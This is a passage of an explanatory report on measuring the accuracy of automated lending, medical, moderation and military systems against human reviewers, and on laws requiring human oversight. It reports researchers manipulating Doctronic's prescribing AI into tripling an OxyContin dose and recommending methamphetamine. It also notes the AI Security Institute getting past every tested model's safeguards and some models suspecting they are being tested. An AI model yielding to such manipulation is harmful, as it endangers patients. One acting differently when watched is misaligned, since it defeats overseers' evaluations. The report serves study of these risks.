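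The 91% is a share of loans, so it leaves out refused applicants. Most refusals come from the fixed requirements each bank sets, such as a minimum credit score. Upstart applies these before it runs its AI model.

Upstart's annual report cites an internal study as evidence that its model improves lending. In the study, the model approved 43% more borrowers than a traditional model, at average interest rates 33% lower. Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report*, a newer version of the study, puts these figures at 41% and 33%. Upstart built the traditional model itself, using seven inputs, compared with more than 2,500 in its own model, and trained it on loans made through its own platform. The company then simulated both models' decisions for everyone who applied in 2025.

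Upstart tried to make the comparison fair by adjusting the simpler model to a similar level of risk and asking industry participants and consultants whether the seven inputs were typical. But a bank's real process may be better or worse than the simpler model. The comparison also counts offers and doesn't include how many of the extra borrowers repaid.

The annual report's evidence on repayment is mostly about investors' returns. Upstart expected its core personal loans from the eight quarters up to September 2025 to earn about 11.3% a year on average, in line with its target. By June 2026, the company was forecasting that personal loans from three of those quarters would miss their targets, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). Investors hear about such shortfalls because borrowers stop paying, but nobody gets a similar warning when a model refuses too many good applicants.

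### What a repayment rate leaves out

A lender records whether each borrower repaid but has no such record for the applicants it refused, so its measures of the model's performance cover only borrowers. This is the problem of selective labels, which the bail study also had to deal with.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those default. The lender can truthfully report that 95% of its borrowers repay. To know how many of its 1,000 decisions were correct, it would also need to know how many of the 400 applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

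| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Correct approvals | Correct refusals | Share of all decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 0 | 57% |
| 100 | 570 | 100 | 67% |
| 200 | 570 | 200 | 77% |
| 300 | 570 | 300 | 87% |
| All 400 | 570 | 400 | 97% |

The repayment rate is 95% in every row. The lender could also raise it by making worse decisions. If it turned away another 100 people, 20 of whom would have defaulted, the rate would rise to 98%, but 80 people who would have repaid would be denied loans.

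Real lenders can refuse a much larger share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 refusals. Borrowers repaid 84% of the loans. Depending on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, anywhere from 11% to 98% of LendingClub's decisions were correct. The extremes are implausible, since lenders usually refuse people for reasons related to risk, but the repayment figures alone can't rule them out.

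Refusing someone who would have repaid isn't always a mistake from the lender's point of view. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, lending pays only when the risk of default is below about 17%. Suppose 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. Lending to all 400 would have earned $300,000 and lost $500,000, so the lender was right to refuse them as a group, even though 300 would have repaid. Those 300 might reasonably disagree. A better model could have identified some of them, but the lender could never tell from its own figures that its model had missed them.

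### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long used reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of accepted ones. It typically assumes that two people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay, even if one was refused and the other accepted. That assumption fails if a loan officer refused one of them because of something the file doesn't mention. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. The records of refused and accepted applicants may also not be comparable. LendingClub recorded the amount that refused applicants had asked for, but the amount it recorded for accepted ones could reflect reductions by its credit department.

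*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Its author co-wrote an earlier analysis that corrected for the missing outcomes, but now concludes that the bank's data cannot identify what the correction is supposed to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates's finding that when lenders retrain models repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while sensitivity collapses, so the model looks better overall but catches fewer of the people who will default.

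Lenders can also mistake a model's agreement with past refusals for evidence that the refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses that was trained only on approved applicants. When its developers applied it to 264 refused applicants, it rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk. They concluded that the refusals had not been arbitrary, which is fair, since the model and the earlier decision-makers evidently reacted to similar facts. But none of the 264 had a chance to repay, so the results can't show whether the model and the decision-makers were wrong about the same applicants.

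Refused applicants sometimes borrow elsewhere, which gives lenders real outcomes to learn from. In late 2025 Upstart matched its past applicants to similar loans they had taken from other companies. According to the shareholder letter in Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*, adding these loans improved accuracy more than 100 times as much on loans the company had not previously won as on the rest. This improvement also suggests that the model had been much weaker on people outside Upstart's own records, a weakness its usual figures would not have shown. Some of those people had turned Upstart down rather than been refused. The matched data still exclude applicants whom every lender refused.

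The most direct remedy is to lend to a few refused applicants, chosen at random, and see whether they repay. Suppose a lender a hundred times larger than the one in the example has 100,000 applicants and refuses 40,000. It lends to 400 of the refused, chosen by lottery, and 100 of them default. The true default rate among the refused is then probably between 21% and 29%, so the share of correct decisions is probably between about 65% and 69%. Without the experiment, it could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. At the earlier prices, the experiment costs $200,000, or about half of 1% of the $42 million the lender earns on its ordinary loans.

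The lottery also leaves 100 borrowers with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records. The lender could offer smaller loans to limit the harm, but those may be easier to repay, so the results would be weaker evidence of whether people could repay the loans they asked for.

### Losing the disagreements between loan officers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The method relies on the same differences in leniency that the bail study used to compare an algorithm with judges.

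Suppose a bank assigns applicants to its loan officers at random. A lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, so the bank learns which of those 800 default. A stricter officer approves 600 of another 1,000, and 45 of them default. The bank has the model rank the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk and reject the 200 it ranks as riskiest. If 30 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model chose better than the stricter officer while approving the same number of people, and the bank can tell this without guessing how refused applicants would have behaved.

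The method cannot assess a model more lenient than the most lenient officer, because nobody knows whether the 200 people that officer refused would have repaid. This is a serious limit for a company like Upstart, whose main selling point is approving people others turn down.

Other remedies also rely on human decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the files contain everything that matters, and proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) praises newer methods that evaluate AI using data collected under the system it is meant to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed these methods, demonstrated them in criminal justice, where people still make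 the decisions.

If the bank replaces its loan officers with one model and one threshold, it loses the variation in leniency that contraction needs. Two applicants with the same data get the same answer, which is fairer to them. But no lenient officer approves the people the model would refuse, so the bank can't learn whether they would have repaid. It could use the old records to justify the switch, but a few years later it couldn't repeat the test on new applicants or in a different economy.

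Some variation in approvals would remain after full automation, because banks change their thresholds. The lenders on Upstart's platform also set different requirements, although three of them made 83% of its loans in 2025. These differences are less useful than random assignment, because when a bank loosens its rules in a good year, the economy also affects how many borrowers repay. A lender that automates fully would do better to replace the accidental variation between its staff with a small lottery that approves some applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would then know more about its refusals than most lenders with human loan officers do, so the loss of variation is a reason to put conditions on automation more than to keep the officers.

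### Less accurate scores for some groups

An overall accuracy figure can also hide how unevenly the errors are distributed. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied credit records for 50 million anonymised American consumers, linked to data on property, mortgages and household characteristics. Because refused applicants had no mortgage outcomes to study, they looked at whether these applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. Among approved applicants, falling behind on those debts was strongly related to mortgage default.

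They then tested how well a widely used credit score separated people who later defaulted from people who didn't. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who kept paying. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. If the score ranked 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly for one group, a 7% lower AUC would mean about 74 for the other.

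The main cause was that many people in these groups had "thin" credit files, with few past loans or a short history. Training a separate model for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight in training, barely narrowed the gap, even with machine learning and more than 200 variables. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the difference in approval rates by roughly half. They add that the problem sustains itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build the record that would make the next score more reliable.

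A lender could miss all this if it looked only at its overall accuracy, just as Meta's headline precision could hide poor decisions about violence and incitement. If minority applicants are a tenth of the total, a drop of 20 percentage points in the model's accuracy for them lowers overall accuracy by only two points.

Reporting accuracy for each group separately helps, but selective labels affect those figures too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit models are for everyone who applies. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about gaps between groups. A model could refuse many more good borrowers in one group than in the other and still look fair because 95% of approved borrowers repay in both groups.

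Blattner and Nelson's diagnosis partly supports the approach of lenders such as Upstart. If thin files are the problem, a lender that also considers bank transactions, employment and education may judge people more accurately than one that relies on credit scores. But some of that information might stand in for race, which led civil rights groups to look closely at Upstart.

### How much accuracy to give up for a fairer model

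In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model independently.

The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), reports no quantitative evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, although the monitors' method couldn't exclude proxies formed by combinations of variables inside the model. The monitors also found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. This isn't illegal by itself, but under their approach it required a search for an alternative model that would serve the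 business as well with a smaller gap.

The monitors found an alternative model that probably qualified, but they and Upstart disagreed about what performing "as well" meant. Every accuracy score has some uncertainty, because a model does better on some batches of loans than on others. The monitors would accept an alternative if its average error fell within the range expected of Upstart's own model. Upstart preferred to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly. It argued that the monitors' rule would damage its business because banks and investors are very sensitive to accuracy.

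Relman Colfax's third report (2022) gives figures for two alternatives but keeps Upstart's actual error score confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large a point is.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (the monitors allowed 10 points) | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval rate of every tested group at least 90% of its comparison group's | Not reported | Yes |
| Change in number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
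| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitors would have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4 if Upstart had not updated its own model in the meantime. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which favours the existing model.

Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, because testing both on the same loans removes much of the chance variation. The monitors were asking whether the difference would matter in practice. In another test, they trained a baseline model and a fairer one on older loans. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the view that small losses in development can shrink in use. But the test used a simplified model, and some information from the later loans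 had influenced which variables the monitors removed.

The monitors acknowledged that neither side could measure accuracy for refused applicants. They also thought Upstart's model overestimated the risk of default. If it did, some of the applicants it refused would have been profitable customers, and a model that approved them might have lost less accuracy than the figures suggest, or none.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, and the monitors praised it for sharing data that they suspected many companies would have kept private. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company as calling the gap for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". By Upstart's own comparison for 2025, its model approves 52% more Black applicants than the traditional model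 would. A large gap could remain despite such an increase, for example if a traditional model approved 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, while Upstart's approved 42% and 30%.

### Slow and biased loan officers

Lenders reply that people are biased too, and slower than models. Upstart's platform made about 1.5 million loans in 2025. If a person had spent 20 minutes on each, the work would have taken 500,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 280 full-time employees. Applicants who needed money quickly would also have had to wait.

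Blattner and Nelson point to a large body of research on discrimination and bias in lending, including among applicants with similar credit scores. They also cite work showing that automated online lenders still give some groups worse terms, and a warning that more flexible models can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Replacing loan officers may therefore remove one source of unfairness but still leave the results unfair.

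In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, in a case that involved both people and models. According to the attorney general's office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

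The attorney general also alleged that Earnest's staff made arbitrary assessments and that the company trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* adds that the process for overriding the models allegedly lacked proper oversight. These were allegations in a settlement, and no court ruled on them. If they are accurate, having people in the process did not protect applicants, and the models could have repeated the staff's biases on a larger scale.

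Earnest also allegedly sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. Accurate reasons matter more in lending than in many other fields, because an applicant who spots a mistake may be the only person who can reveal a wrong refusal. In the European Union, a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA treated some credit scores as automated decisions, so that applicant may be able to ask for a person to intervene. If that person approves the loan, the lender eventually learns whether the model was wrong. People who complain aren't a random sample of those refused, so the lender can't calculate an error rate from their repayments, but it can learn which kinds of good borrower its model rejects.

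## Attackers, changed conditions and inconsistent answers

A lender could estimate its model's error rate for this year's applicants by giving loans to a random sample of those it refused. The error rate might be different next year, because some applicants may have learned what to put on the form or a recession may have changed who can repay. A language model may also give a different answer to the same application on another day.

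### Cases made to fool the system

Most tests use ordinary cases, which nobody designed to cause a mistake. In use, some cases come from people who want the system to fail, such as a scammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two kinds. If *s* is the share of crafted cases, then

overall error = (1 − *s*) × error on ordinary cases + *s* × error on crafted cases

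Suppose a model gets 1% of ordinary cases wrong and 60% of cases crafted by attackers. The human reviewers it would replace get 3% of the ordinary cases wrong and 20% of the crafted ones.

| Share of crafted cases | Model's overall error | Reviewers' overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 4.7% |

When crafted cases are rare, the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the reviewers. Once crafted cases exceed about 5% of the total, the model makes more mistakes than the reviewers, even though neither has changed.

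The share of crafted cases is unlikely to stay fixed, because success attracts more attempts. If an attempt costs a fraudster $5 and a success pays $20, attacking the reviewers loses $1 on average and attacking the model gains $7. Fraudsters who left the reviewers alone would have a reason to start once the model took over. An organisation that measured the share while people were still checking would then underestimate what the model will face. It could discourage attackers by making attempts more expensive or by reducing their success rate below 25%, the break-even rate in this example.

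A random audit is a poor way to find this weakness. If crafted cases made up 0.5% of decisions, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five, too few to estimate how often they succeed. Organisations therefore use red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws before real attackers do.

Content moderation is an obvious target because a user whose post is removed can change it and try again. Meta's precision figure wouldn't include a post that evaded removal, and its prevalence estimate would count the post only if whoever labelled the sample recognised it despite the disguise.

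Tests of the safety rules built into AI models suggest how hard such gaps are to close. In December 2025 the UK government announced that its AI Security Institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Finding a general method for doing so had become much harder, though, taking several hours instead of minutes. That is progress, but only one attacker has to work for those hours if others can copy the method. We also can't convert the result into an error rate for moderation, which is a different task.

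Armies have long used camouflage and decoys to fool human observers, and they have the same reasons to fool image recognition software. Camouflage makes the software miss targets, and convincing decoys cause false alarms, which may draw strikes onto places where there are civilians. Even without a copy of the software, an enemy can see which vehicles get hit and adapt. A test on pictures of undisguised vehicles is therefore weak evidence of how the software will perform against an enemy who knows about it.

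### The attack on Doctronic's AI

In March 2026 researchers showed that they could manipulate the AI of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), they used relatively simple methods to make it spread vaccine conspiracy theories, triple a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. They said the flaws remained after they warned the company in January.

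The researchers work for Mindgard, a London company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI and so benefits from publicity about them. MedCity News (2026) reports that the flaws are in a chatbot made by Doctronic, whereas Axios reports that the target was the system that powers the refill bot. The difference matters because the pilot has restrictions that a general health chatbot may lack. For example, the pilot is not allowed to renew controlled substances such as OxyContin.

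The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the report had identified potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It said the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. This is a good answer about patients who use the service honestly but a weaker one about people who don't, because a system can be safe for typical users and still fail often when someone attacks it.

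Attackers have little to gain from the pilot's drug list, since few people would go to much trouble to obtain blood pressure pills. A doctor also still had to approve every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The hard stops would then have to work without a doctor approving each renewal first. The 91% agreement rate from the pilot's first months is a poor predictor of whether they would, because it came from patients making ordinary requests.

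A red team can show that an attack is possible, but not how many people will try it. Mindgard's findings are good evidence that Doctronic's AI had serious weaknesses, but they don't show how often patients would have been harmed.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

A test can also mislead when nobody is trying to fool the system. The best-documented case in medicine involves a model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, every 15 minutes.

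Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. An AUC of 0.5 means a model ranks patients no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

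The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

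The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics because she suspects an infection and the model then raises the patient's score, the higher score partly reflects her judgement. A hospital that used such results to justify having fewer doctors watch for sepsis would be removing one of the model's sources of information.

Results also varied between hospitals, so Michigan's was not typical of them all. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, equal to Epic's best figure.

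Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a more flexible model that combines many decision trees, addressed the earlier problems with its method, and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They also ran the first version in the background on the same patients, and the second version performed better at every site.

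| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, when the model caught 60% of sepsis cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the outside results broadly matched the developer's, which suggests that criticism and local training can fix much of the problem. But the sites still differed a lot. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Michigan also had the lowest share of correct alerts, even though sepsis was more than twice as common there as at MetroHealth in Ohio. Higher prevalence normally raises that share, but the model gave more false alarms among Michigan's patients,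 whose cases tended to be more complicated.

Even these figures leave out some of the patients who most needed help. The second version can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded those who developed sepsis before then. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The alerts may also have influenced the study's results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis did not become more common after the hospitals introduced the new version.

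Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this problem by running the second version for almost six months without showing staff the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared its predictions for 198,494 visits with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. They found no decline in performance during the study, though six months is a short time to look for one.

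The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 for people admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day or soon after, and almost none of them had sepsis. Including so many low-risk patients made the model look better than it was for the patients doctors found hardest to assess.

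### Tanks in the snow

Weather can cause a larger drop. In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that the American military's Maven system correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are nearly three years old, and newer software may do much better, but they illustrate how an average can hide poor performance in bad conditions. If a system is right 60% of the time in clear weather and 30% in snow, and it snows on one day in ten, its average for the year is 57%, but an army that attacks on a snowy day can expect it to be right only 30% of the time.

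Maven has some protection against this because it doesn't depend on one camera. According to CSIS, the version used by the US military's Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Radar can detect a vehicle through cloud that hides it from a satellite camera. The extra sources help only if they are working at the time and staff know when to distrust the picture.

A test can itself be an unusual condition for a language model. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some models now suspect that they are being tested. Their behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

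### Right once, wrong the next time

Accuracy tests usually count one answer to each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the right answer consistently. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions, and 18 models answered them repeatedly.

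The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all versions of a question. Weaker models' scores fell much further. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. This is a concern for anyone using such models to judge photographs or video.

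Part of the fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People would also score lower under this rule. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in an earlier trial, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. But they still give good reason not to treat one correct answer as proof that a model can do the task reliably.

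Inconsistency also helps attackers. If a model wrongly approves 3% of fraudulent claims and each try is independent, someone who submits the same claim 20 times has a 46% chance of at least one approval. The organisation can prevent this by limiting resubmissions or keeping the first answer. But honest applicants would then have no way to correct a wrong refusal that a second try might have reversed, unless they could appeal to someone else.

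Some systems are much more consistent. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI grader re-marked transcripts of 50 students' oral exams five times each. Of the 250 new marks, 241 were within five points of the original. This is good evidence of consistency, but a grader that misjudged an answer the same way every time could have produced the same result.

### Millions of identical mistakes

Consistency is harmful when the answer is wrong. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each decide 1,000 benefit claims and get 1% wrong. They make 10,000 mistakes, mostly scattered across different kinds of claim because the reviewers misunderstand different things. A model that decides all million claims with the same error rate also makes 10,000 mistakes, but they could all affect people with one unusual kind of pension. All of those people might lose their benefits, and running the same model again wouldn't help.

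Criminals can also exploit a shared blind spot more easily than the separate mistakes of human reviewers. If someone files 100 false claims of the same kind, reviewers who catch one in ten will catch about ten of them, and any of those could start an investigation. A model that can't recognise that kind of fraud will approve all 100.

However, identical mistakes are easier to repair if someone notices them, as Meta's staff did when a bug more than doubled the company's wrongful removals. Engineers can then correct the pension problem for every future claim and search the old decisions for everyone affected. Correcting a misunderstanding among 1,000 reviewers takes longer, and nobody may know which of them had it.

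A second model may miss the first model's mistakes because it makes the same ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 visual questions, and every model got 461 of them (16%) wrong in every run. If each model had failed on 60% of the questions and their failures had been unrelated, all eight would have failed together on fewer than 2%. Some overlap is natural because some questions are harder than others, and the count does not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the test later. Even so, an organisation that has one model check another should measure how often they make the same mistakes before relying on the check.

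### People are deceived, tire and vary too

Human reviewers can fail in these ways too. Patients lie to doctors to get drugs, and scammers fool bank staff. Reviewers get tired during a shift, and a doctor who moves to a new hospital may misjudge patients unlike those she trained on. A fair comparison would test people and the machine on the same crafted cases and under the same bad conditions. The reviewers' better results on crafted cases in the fraudster example were invented, so they aren't evidence that people do better in practice.

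People also disagree with one another and with themselves, and training doesn't remove the differences. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes using chatbots to conduct exams, cites experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers who marked the same papers gave grades dozens of points apart. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another study, 28 graders marked programming assignments using the same guide and showed almost no agreement.

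A model can be at least as good a judge as any one person under these conditions. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and pairs of them gave exactly the same rating only 58% of the time on average. An AI judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers concluded that replacing the AI judge with a fifth person would not make the ratings more reliable.

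The AI agreed most closely with the majority view of the four people, probably because combining their ratings cancelled out some of their individual mistakes. Asking one model the same question four times can also cancel out random mistakes, but not a mistake it makes every time. Reviewers who decide without seeing the model's answer can catch some of those repeated mistakes, which is a reason to keep a few reviewers even when the model is more accurate than any one of them.

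## Legal requirements for human oversight and how they have held

Some laws require a person to take part however accurate the model is, so an organisation may have to keep its reviewers even when the model makes fewer mistakes than they do. Other laws let a model work alone once its maker has shown that it performs well enough. Under either kind of law, an organisation may be able to comply with a token check, in which someone approves the output without examining the case.

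| Rule | What a person must do | Does good performance relax it? | Could a token check satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Take part in decisions with serious effects, or step in on request where an exception applies | No | Less easily since a 2023 judgment |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Step in on request | No | Involvement must be "meaningful", which a minister can define |
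| EU AI Act, biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | No | Yes, if both defer to the software |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk uses | Be able to overrule and stop the system | To some extent | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, complaints | Supervise decisions on users' complaints | No | Possibly |
| California's law on health insurers | Make every denial based on medical need | No | Not lawfully, but outsiders can't easily tell |
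| US rules on medical devices | Nothing, if the evidence supports use without a doctor | Yes | No check required |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | To some extent | Probably |

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies and most public bodies that handle personal data in the European Union. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and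 contest the result.

This test does not depend on the model's accuracy. A lender has the same duties whether its model errs half as often as its staff or twice as often.

If a bank employee signs each refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the decision wasn't "solely" automated, and the applicant may lose the right to have anyone reconsider. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held the score itself to be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a bank employee who merely follows the score therefore doesn't exempt the process from Article 22.

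Under the judgment, Article 22 is more likely to apply to a more accurate score, because lenders have more reason to rely on it. But courts still have to decide how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether staff are following it blindly.

A later case concerned what people need to know to contest a decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula isn't enough, but Dun & Bradstreet could show her how different personal data would have changed the result. If it says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give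 the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. A statement that the model is right about 95% of applicants would not meet the requirement to explain the decision, because it doesn't show why the model scored her as it did.

While the court was strengthening Article 22, the European Commission tried to loosen it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws proposed in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposal would have listed the cases in which organisations may automate. It would also have let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

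Member states resisted the plan to weaken Article 22. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that the plan was gone from the Council of the EU's February 2026 draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Governments were still negotiating the text, so the change could return. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recounts that negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI part of the package on 7 May, while the data protection part followed a separate timeline.

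### The UK's looser version

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations can automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

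Ministers thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. Measured accuracy had little to do with their reasons. A company doesn't have to show that its model performs well before it removes the person who used to decide. It must still honour the right to human intervention afterwards, even if its record is excellent.

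The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This wording deals with token checks more clearly than the original did, but it leaves "meaningful" open, and a minister can issue regulations on what counts. The regulations could require that reviewers have enough time and authority, or they could declare that a quick glance is sufficient. The data protection regulator began consulting on its own guidance in March 2026.

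The police can set the safeguards aside for limited reasons, such as protecting national security or an inquiry. The government's summary, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, explains that a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This review protects people who would never have learned of the decision and so could not have appealed it.

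### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. It doesn't apply to military systems. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

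Nobody has to review each decision, however. The oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a lender could argue that its model's good record justifies lighter supervision, such as one trained employee overseeing 50,000 automated decisions a month. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as effective, and the text sets no minimum number of cases to review or minutes to spend.

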